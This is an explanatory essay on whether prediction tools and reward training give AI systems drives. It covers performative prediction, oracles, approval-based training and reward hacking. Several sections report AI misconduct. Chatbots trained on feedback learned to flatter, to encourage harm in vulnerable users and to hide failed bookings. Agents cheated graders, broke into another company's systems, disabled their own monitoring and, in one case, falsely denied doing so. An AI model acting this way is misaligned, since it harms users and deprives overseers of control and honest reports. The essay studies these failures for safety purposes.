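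Boudry is more optimistic about what would happen if the ban failed. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI helps to find and stop feral AI. He says parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, partly because a parasite without a host dies too. This is reassuring about programs that run on computers people build and power, since they would need us to keep doing so. It would not apply to the self-sustaining AI that Ellen and Landry have in mind.

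Rana and Singh want to replace this argument over timing with an inspection. They say regulators should ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and check five things: whether it can start new instances of itself; whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions; whether it can produce variants; whether anything selects among them; and whether it has access to things like browsers and cloud computers. They also propose that developers record each system's ancestry and that no system be able to rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision.

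This list is sensible, although many ordinary agents would already have several of the five properties. Rana and Singh mention an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single long run. It produces and keeps variation, but a single agent is not yet a population. The danger comes from having all five properties at once, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each is too much.

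### What a question-answering tool is missing

A program that only answers questions returns some text and stops. Its developer decides how many copies to run, and the copies of a given release are normally identical, so a company could run a million of them for years without any evolution.

To change this, someone would have to give the model a way to run commands and use other computers, and a memory or weights it could alter and pass on. People would also have to stop controlling which copies keep running. Developers already supply several of these things when they turn a model into an agent.

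Selection among self-copying systems can't explain how a pure tool would begin to act on the world, since a program has to act before it can copy itself. But it might explain how agents that already act could acquire something like a survival drive. Tierra's programs were too simple to have standing aims, but if self-copying systems could plan, selection would favour those that planned for their own survival.

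In one possible exception, people do the copying. A chatbot might write an unusual set of instructions for itself, and a user who likes the result might post them online. Other users then paste them into their own conversations, where the chatbot produces slightly different versions, and some of those get posted too. Versions that urge the reader to pass them on will tend to spread furthest. The text evolves, much as chain letters did when people copied them by hand, but the chatbot only produces text and its weights don't change.

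## Predictions that change what they predict

A system trained only to make forecasts is about as pure a tool as anyone could build, but its forecasts may still change outcomes because people react to them, as when the bankruptcy forecaster alarms lenders. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines a prediction as self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-refuting if making it lowers that chance.

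*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general machine learning theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

### Stable models and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the mix of cases that arises once people act on its predictions. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those cases:

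PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, the model can lower this risk either by fitting the cases better or by bringing about cases that are easier to fit.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the cases it has brought about, no other model would do better. Retraining it on fresh data then returns the same model.

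A simplified version of the paper's coin example shows the difference. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the real chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5). The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 0.83, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating puts the forecast slightly off the real chance, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.1833.

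Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the mix of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that a change in the forecast moves the real chance by a smaller amount. The coin meets this condition because its ε is 0.2, and retraining from a forecast of 0.5 gives 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748.

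When the condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, an event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds.

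### Two forecasts that would both come true

There can also be more than one stable forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose, with a different curve from the one in their paper, that publishing p makes the real chance of a run

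f(p) = p − 2(p − 0.1)(p − 0.35)(p − 0.6)

A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. Each retraining replaces p with f(p). A forecast that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.674, 0.646 and 0.631, and continues toward 0.6. One that starts at 0.3 drifts down to 0.1. The fixed points at 0.1 and 0.6 are stable, but the one at 0.35 is unstable, so any forecast above 0.35 ends at 0.6 and any below it ends at 0.1.

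The two forecasts are equally honest, but they do not score equally well:

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.02 | about 0.05 | 0.217 |

The first forecast determines which of the two stable forecasts retraining reaches, regardless of their scores. If the first forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, retraining ends at 0.6, the worse-scoring of the two, 65% of the time. Retraining does change the world, since a run is six times as likely at 0.6 as at 0.1.

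Suppose a developer tries out forecasters on many similar banks for several years and keeps the ones with the lowest average loss. A forecaster that settled at 0.1 will beat one that settled at 0.6. The selection therefore favours calm banks, although nobody gave it any goal concerning banks, and it does so only because unlikely events are easy to forecast. If the two stable forecasts were 0.4 and 0.95, the average losses would be 0.673 and 0.199, and the same selection would favour an almost certain run.

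The last row of the table shows that a process free to choose any forecast would do even better by publishing a dishonest forecast of 2% when the real chance was 5%.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, which is further evidence that retraining doesn't optimize for good scores. The paper concludes that developers need methods that lower performative risk directly. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants accurate predictions and doesn't mind how the world changes, but following it means deliberately giving the model an incentive to influence events.

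*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example in which the best-scoring forecast could lead to most patients dying. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Retraining makes the forecasts alternate between high and low, because a high forecast brings extra care, which saves most patients and leads to a low forecast next time. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care, so 90% of these patients die and the expected log loss is about 0.44. A forecast slightly above 70% would save most of them, but its expected log loss would be higher, at about 1.03.

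### The argument over Predict-O-Matic

Whether a predictor would come to steer events therefore depends on whether its training works like retraining or like comparing long-run scores. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this question through an argument about a very powerful prediction machine. An intern points out that several answers may be self-consistent, so the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine isn't choosing anything, because after each forecast, training moves it toward the output that would have matched what happened rather than reinforcing whatever scored well.

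An economist then compares the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The market rewards traders for making its prices more accurate, but also for betting on a surprising event and then causing it. If parts of the machine compete for influence over its forecasts, they might have a similar incentive. Demski doesn't endorse any of the characters' views, and meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them had got it right.

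The mathematician is correct about ordinary gradient descent, as the bank example shows. If the forecast p rises slightly, the expected loss changes for two reasons, and the total slope is

(slope with the real chance held fixed) + (slope from changing the real chance) × f′(p)

where f′(p) is how fast the real chance rises with the forecast. Gradient descent computes only the first term, because it treats what happened as given. At 0.6 this term is zero, so training stops there. The second term is about −0.30, so a method that included it would raise the forecast above 0.6, making a run more likely and easier to predict. Steering would require that second term, or something that does the same job.

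### Training on the past

The case that a predictor won't learn to influence outcomes is strongest when it trains on a fixed record of the past, because its predictions can't change that record. A language model's predictions can't change the text it trains on, just as a forecast made today can't cause a bank run last year.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves just as they do in any other data. A predictor might therefore know that a certain machine makes influential forecasts without treating that machine as "itself". If it did try to work out its own next forecast, it might have to simulate itself simulating itself without end, or fall back on a rough guess. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain how such a predictor might go wrong.

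Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the post, pointed out that this assumes the training data are fixed. If developers instead let the machine publish forecasts, waited for the events and then updated it, its forecasts would affect the outcomes it trains on. John_Maxwell answered that gradient descent still wouldn't account for this effect in advance.

Both have a point. Online updating by plain gradient descent is a form of retraining, so it can change the world without favouring outcomes that are easier to predict. But a developer could also treat each forecast as an action and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring forecasts more likely. The score would then include the forecast's effect on the outcome, so training would supply the missing second term. The developer might think of both methods simply as training for accuracy.

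Even learning that never compares scores can greatly change what happens. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, described a machine that predicts A or B each day, in proportion to how often it expects each to happen. Whenever it predicts B, B happens. Whenever it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. A machine that predicts B on half of all days will see B on 50.5% of them, so it starts to predict B slightly more often, which makes B more common. Eventually it predicts B every day and is always right, and A stops happening, even though nothing in its training favoured B for being easy to predict.

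### Models that look for self-consistent answers

A model might also learn to account for its own influence. Suppose it first predicts X, but then predicts that people will react to that forecast and cause Y instead. It then considers how people would react to a forecast of Y, and continues until it finds a forecast that would still come true after being published. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a model can do this without knowing that the forecast is its own, if it believes there is some machine whose predictions always seem to come true and revises its beliefs in this circular way.

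Such a model could still be doing no more than simulating retraining internally. If it starts with a guess of 0.5 and repeatedly computes what would happen next, it will arrive at 0.6. It would favour an outcome only if it found both 0.6 and 0.1, compared their expected scores and reported the better one.

Hudson lists this kind of search as one of four ways a predictor could start exploiting the effects of its predictions, even if developers don't use gradients to train it on those effects. The others are selection on top of gradient descent, as in Krueger and colleagues' outer-loop experiments, training methods that don't use gradients, and generalisation from historical data to situations in which the model can influence the outcome.

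Generalisation is the hardest of these to rule out. A model trained on old records might learn to report the probability that fits the evidence, or it might learn to report whatever will get the lowest expected loss. The two rules give identical answers on fixed records, so their loss is the same. Their answers differ only after release, when a forecast can affect its own accuracy.

One reply is that a half-trained model following the second rule would sometimes treat a training example as a chance to influence the world and give a worse forecast, so training would remove the habit. This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce a model that gives up accuracy now for an advantage later. The reply is less convincing when the model is choosing between self-consistent forecasts. A newspaper that publishes 0.1 is just as accurate as one that publishes 0.6, so training has no error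 to correct.

None of this shows that current models follow the second rule. Models trained on old text don't need it, and the first rule is simpler because it doesn't require working out how readers will react.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive even from an extremely intelligent system that is determined to maximise its reward. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

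1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random process decides whether to hide it.
2. Usually the answer stays visible. The oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer.
3. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle's reward therefore never depends on what readers do. It earns the most reward by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the real world to the oracle's reward.

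Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit, from 0 to 25, if the prediction stayed hidden. If investors saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6, it predicted 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because the company would have earned 10.5 once it was published.

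So the method's forecasts can be wrong once people read them. Sometimes that is what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope the answers will turn out to be self-negating. In the hospital example, a counterfactual oracle would predict a 90% chance of death, the staff would give extra care, and only 20% of the patients would die.

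To teach the oracle this, someone has to hide some of its forecasts, and those patients go without extra care. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so hiding 1% of them gives it one training example for every 100 questions. Its questions must have outcomes that an automatic system can check without anyone tampering with it. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may start predicting a world in which they have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the system's model of the world. This would avoid withholding real forecasts, but the result would depend on how good that model is.

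Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to do anything, but it does little about self-fulfilling forecasts, because the newspaper's AI could start a bank run by publishing a single number.

### Changing the score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Log loss and squared error are both proper. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better rule could also keep forecasters honest when they can influence the outcome.

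Under ordinary scoring rules and fairly general conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. The researchers simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and scored the forecasts by squared error. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting true probabilities was 0.10. These were simple artificial worlds, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

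When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, special scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as anyone likes. They do this by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The special rules also always favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so a newspaper AI trained with them might be very accurate and still have an incentive to cause a run.

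Oesterheld and colleagues suggest avoiding this preference by holding the outcome fixed while improving the forecast, then repeating the process, which is again a form of retraining. If the process converges, the forecast is honest and was not selected for making the outcome easy to predict, but chance may still have decided whether the forecast for the bank settled at 0.1 or 0.6.

Another idea is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as a patient's chance of dying with extra care and without it. The forecaster can then influence which action people take. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster expects a log loss of 0.693, because people will choose the first action. If the forecaster falsely reports a 20% chance for that action, people choose the second, and its expected loss falls to 0.562.

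Hudson would make two or more forecasters compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the world more predictable helps all of them equally, so it doesn't improve any forecaster's score. If one forecaster lies, its rivals can outscore it by telling the truth. Hudson proves that people can then identify the best action, and in a small simulated environment this training removed manipulative habits that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters won't.

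### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal is to build a predictor that never chooses its predictions for their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced this design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. One part generates cause-and-effect theories and weighs them by how well they explain the data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. If training succeeded perfectly, each question would have exactly one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its influence.

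The newspaper example exposes a gap in this argument. If the system knows that the newspaper will publish its answer, then "How likely is a run?" has more than one self-consistent answer. Bengio and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 formal version by treating publication as an action whose effects the system can predict. "How likely is a run if the newspaper publishes 0.6?" has only one answer, 0.6. If the newspaper publishes 0.3 instead, the answer is about 0.29. Separate software then searches for forecasts that would be accurate once published, and chooses between them (here, 0.1 and 0.6) by explicit rules that people can inspect, so the choice is no longer hidden inside a neural network.

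People would have to write those rules carefully. If no forecast would come true, the software can publish the one closest to the outcome it would produce. In the hospital example that is 70%, the forecast that leads to the most deaths. A guardrail is supposed to block harmful answers by comparing the risk of publishing a forecast with the risk of withholding it. But if staff give no extra care when they have no forecast, just as many patients would die if it were withheld, so the guardrail would allow the 70% forecast.

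The formal version also requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward or select a predictor for what happens after they release it. They must train it on a fixed dataset. They may later add the observed effects of its forecasts to the data for a future training run, as ordinary facts about the world, but may not use them to correct the current run.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

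chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar losses. C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They also expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects. The proof assumes a limit on C, so the result depends on the argument for that limit.

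The result covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It leaves out isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several predictors. A single forecast could start a bank run, so the main protection in that case is the ban on training for consequences, not the mathematical limit. The full design would also be expensive to try, because developers could not start from an existing language model.

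Even if developers followed the ban, new versions would still learn from a world that earlier versions had changed. As with any retraining, this could move a bank toward 0.1 or 0.6 without favouring either. A company could favour one simply by releasing two versions, comparing their forecasts with what happened, and keeping the more accurate version. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid this, but most companies would see it as ordinary quality control.

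## Reward for results and for approval

Developers can't look up the correct reply to someone who asks whether to quit a job, so they can't train a chatbot on such questions by comparing its answers with what happened. They usually use reinforcement learning instead. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward for an answer depends on several things, including whether users like it. A user liking an answer is a small effect on the world, so even a single training run on one model can give it a habit because of what the habit does to people.

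### A rule that strengthens whatever preceded reward

Researchers call the simplest method of this kind a policy gradient. (REINFORCE, which Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma, is the standard example.) The model gives every possible answer a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and gets a reward R. Training then adjusts each weight w:

new w = old w + η × R × (slope of the log probability of that answer with respect to w)

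A reward of 1 makes the answer more likely next time, a reward of 0 changes nothing, and a negative reward makes the answer less likely.

On average, these adjustments raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all answers of each answer's probability times its average reward. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so adjusting the weights after many sampled answers moves them up the slope of that sum.

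R enters the formula as a number, with no term for how the answer led to it, so the developer doesn't need to know. Whatever the answer did to the reader has already changed R. A policy gradient therefore includes this kind of effect, which ordinary gradient descent left out for the bank forecaster.

Take a chatbot that gives people its opinion of their business plans. Users approve of its honest answers 60% of the time and its flattering ones 80% of the time. An approved answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. A single number x, called a logit, sets the probability p of flattery through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so flattery and honesty are equally likely when x is 0. The slope of the log probability is then 0.5 for flattery and −0.5 for honesty, and the average push on x is

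0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.05

or, more briefly, p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Users approve of most honest answers, and each approval makes honesty more likely, but flattery gets more of these pushes. With a learning rate of 1, about 66 average updates take flattery from half of all answers to 90%.

The calculation would be the same if the more popular answers were clearer rather than more flattering. This is why training on approval often improves chatbots but can't distinguish a better answer from one that only feels better.

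One could describe this as selection among answers. But if trial and error inside a single system counts as evolution, then so does much of AI training, and nobody can cite a lack of evolution as a reason to think AI lacks drives.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

Flattery raises approval immediately, but making a user dependent on the chatbot may lower approval at first and raise it only later. Whether training favours the second behaviour depends on which rewards training adds together. An episode is the series of steps whose rewards count toward the same total. In the rule above, R for each answer becomes the total reward from that answer to the end of the episode.

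Suppose a chatbot can open with a helpful answer, which users approve of 80% of the time, or with one that makes them doubt their own judgement, which they approve of 70% of the time. After the helpful opening, they approve of 80% of later answers. After the second kind, they rely on the chatbot more and approve of 95%.

| Answers that count | Total after helpful opening | Total after undermining opening | Difference |
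|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.65 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 8.00 | 9.25 | +1.25 |

If only the first answer counts toward the reward, training pushes the chatbot away from undermining the user. If two answers count, training pushes it toward undermining the user, and with ten answers this push is 25 times as strong as with two. Discounting later rewards weakens the effect. With two answers, training favors undermining the user only if the discount factor γ is above two thirds.

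Episode length therefore sets a limit on how far ahead this kind of training can teach a model to reach. A company that ends every episode with the conversation gives no reward for bringing the user back next week. (It could bring that reward back in by choosing between finished versions according to long-run use, as Meta does with its recommenders.)

### Manipulating simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when users' approval is the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users in effect gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the results. Their training method differs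 in detail from the policy gradient, but it also makes liked answers more likely.

The researchers used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of setting, with conversations of one or two turns:

| Setting | Turns | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | 1 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | 2 | No mention of the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
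| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in these settings, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

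The advice setting is the closest to a tool that acts on the world through its user. The chatbot only writes text, but the user decides what to do after the first answer and before the second, and a good experience raises the later ratings. Training greatly increased how often users took the harmful option. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, because they made the simulated users enjoy the harmful choice. The result shows that rewarding a model over just two turns can teach it to steer what people do when that raises its reward.

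Most people don't reward a counsellor for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran the personal-problems setting again with only 2% of users giving such rewards. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them to take drugs, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

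An example with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of harmful encouragement 20% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. A chatbot that treats all users alike does best by giving sound advice, which gets approval 79.2% of the time. One that can tell the two groups apart can raise this by one percentage point, to 80.2%, by giving harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users, so 98% of users would never see a bad answer.

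In a large service, such a minority is a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 2% of that is 10 million.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the trained models often scored no worse than the original model on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

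Another remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. But the chatbot was still rewarded for approval, and it learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

It is hard to say whether these models were aiming at approval or had merely picked up habits that earned it. When Williams and colleagues let one model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, although it had not written out any reasoning during training. Sometimes it planned openly to manipulate the user for that supposed good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and they don't treat it as proof of intent. A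 tendency to act on the world doesn't require intent, though. The chatbot discouraged travel because doing so had changed how users responded.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. The users were language models that the researchers had prompted to be exploitable, so the results are weak evidence of how many real people could be exploited this way. The conversations were also very short. When the researchers extended training to as many as 10 steps, it became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over one or two steps. The experiment therefore leaves the prediction about long episodes largely untested, because a better training method might have found the more distant rewards.

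### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes included better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked like an improvement when tested separately.

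In the business-plan example, adding a second reward that is 0.3 higher on average for honesty than for flattery would turn the push of 0.05 toward flattery into a push of 0.025 toward honesty. Halving its weight would turn the push back toward flattery. A developer could therefore cause the problem just by changing the balance between rewards, without deciding to reward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. One was a trial that measured approval from a small number of users, and the model had been trained partly to win approval. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive results.

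This is good evidence that the process happens outside simulations, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery the thumbs-up reward caused on its own.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Counting later feedback too would help if people come to regret having been flattered and say so. But if the later signal is how often they return, a longer episode also rewards the model for making them dependent.

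### When a grader misses the shortcut

Companies also reward models for results, such as a program that passes its tests. An automated grader usually checks the result, and the policy gradient reinforces whatever behavior passes.

Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly only 2% of the time, while a shortcut fools the grader 30% of the time. If the agent tries the shortcut on 1% of its attempts, the push toward it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.28, or about 0.003. When it uses the shortcut half the time, the push is 0.07. So a habit that hardly appears early in training can spread quickly later. If the developer subtracts 1 whenever the grader catches a shortcut, the average reward for taking one becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and training discourages shortcuts overall. However, any kind of shortcut that the grader always misses still earns full reward.

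By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May and June, in which its agents ignored instructions or did things that nobody had authorised. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who explains some of this trouble by saying that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. In one of the cases, an automated grader marked some of the agent's improperly obtained answers as correct and others as incorrect.

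OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly supports this. It reports that attempts to get around the limits of the training environment became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. The company says this may have contributed to a serious incident that July, when agents broke into another company's systems during a test. To show that the reward was responsible, someone would have to repeat the run with the shortcuts blocked and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

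The problem occurs at more than one company. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), finds that modern agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. Some reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and some break an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning. The survey cites a finding that 72% of such episodes include an explicit written rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The chatbot that gave harmful advice similarly justified it as being for the user's own good.

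The misbehaviour of these systems shows that a result-based reward can teach a capable model to manipulate the grader or the surrounding software instead of doing the task. But these systems are agents, so their behaviour doesn't show that a pure question-answering tool would do the same. A tool that only writes text has fewer ways to manipulate its score, and its main one is to influence the person or program reading its answers.

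### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same thing. He used "want" to describe behaviour, without making any claim about feelings. An AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

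Soares reasoned that long projects in the real world keep going wrong in unpredictable ways. A system that drifts to a new target after every setback won't finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target and finding ways around obstacles. He thought this was almost a tautology. He also claimed, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to want things that once went along with that, such as good meals and admiring friends, and they now use birth control to avoid having children.

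Soares's claim that ability at long tasks requires wanting is hard to dispute if wanting is defined by behaviour, but that definition is weak. As he pointed out himself, a chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense because it gets there however its opponent plays. This is not a drive, because a drive would have to outlast the game. A system must want something during a long task, but nothing in the argument implies that the wanting must continue afterwards.

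One critic expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without any general goals that carried over between situations. The critic thought most of the apparent agency would come from surrounding software that prompted the model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out, summarise and repeat. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random one from an American bookshop and, if that happened, an 85% chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", even though almost the whole disagreement was about that.

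Under a definition proposed in a different reply, a system is as tool-like as possible if it has no *unconditional* preferences about the outside world and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to be that of a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator, for example, is useful inside a system that pursues some goal, but it has no preference about anything beyond its own sum. A model trained only to predict varied text mostly fits the definition, while one trained by reinforcement learning on rare, distant rewards does not. So even under this defence of tool-like AI, the danger comes from rewarding long-run results.

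*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction. This fits Soares's prediction that skill at long tasks brings a habit of removing obstacles, and it suggests that the habit lay partly in the model and not only in its prompts.

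But the model was still pursuing tasks that people had given it, and OpenAI could change how it did them. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them helped keep it within its limits for longer. After the July incident, OpenAI also found that the rate of break-ins in a test could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A persistent habit that depends this much on its setting looks more like a conditional preference than a drive, though a hundredfold reduction still leaves some break-ins.

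### "Benign" over-persistence

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, drew a similar distinction about the July incident. He told Scientific American that the agents had gone "rogue" in the sense that an instruction to solve a task led to something clearly unintended, not in the sense that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

Two incidents from October 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that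 OpenAI didn't count these among its most severe incidents.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence could explain why an agent removes a monitor that keeps it from finishing a task. It explains the false denial less well. The agent might have made that denial because it had been rewarded for reports that please users, or because it was mistaken about what it had done.

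Experiments could separate these explanations. If over-persistence is the cause, agents should remove monitoring about as often as they remove other equally inconvenient software, and should leave it alone when it isn't in the way. Removing monitors that did not interfere with the task would suggest another cause. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

### Winning a game and wanting to play

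Drexler replies in *The Resource Frame* that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. The policy gradient supports this as long as each game is a separate episode. Rewards are then added up only within each game, so no update favours playing more games. For the same reason, a chatbot with a separate reward for each conversation isn't trained to seek more conversations.

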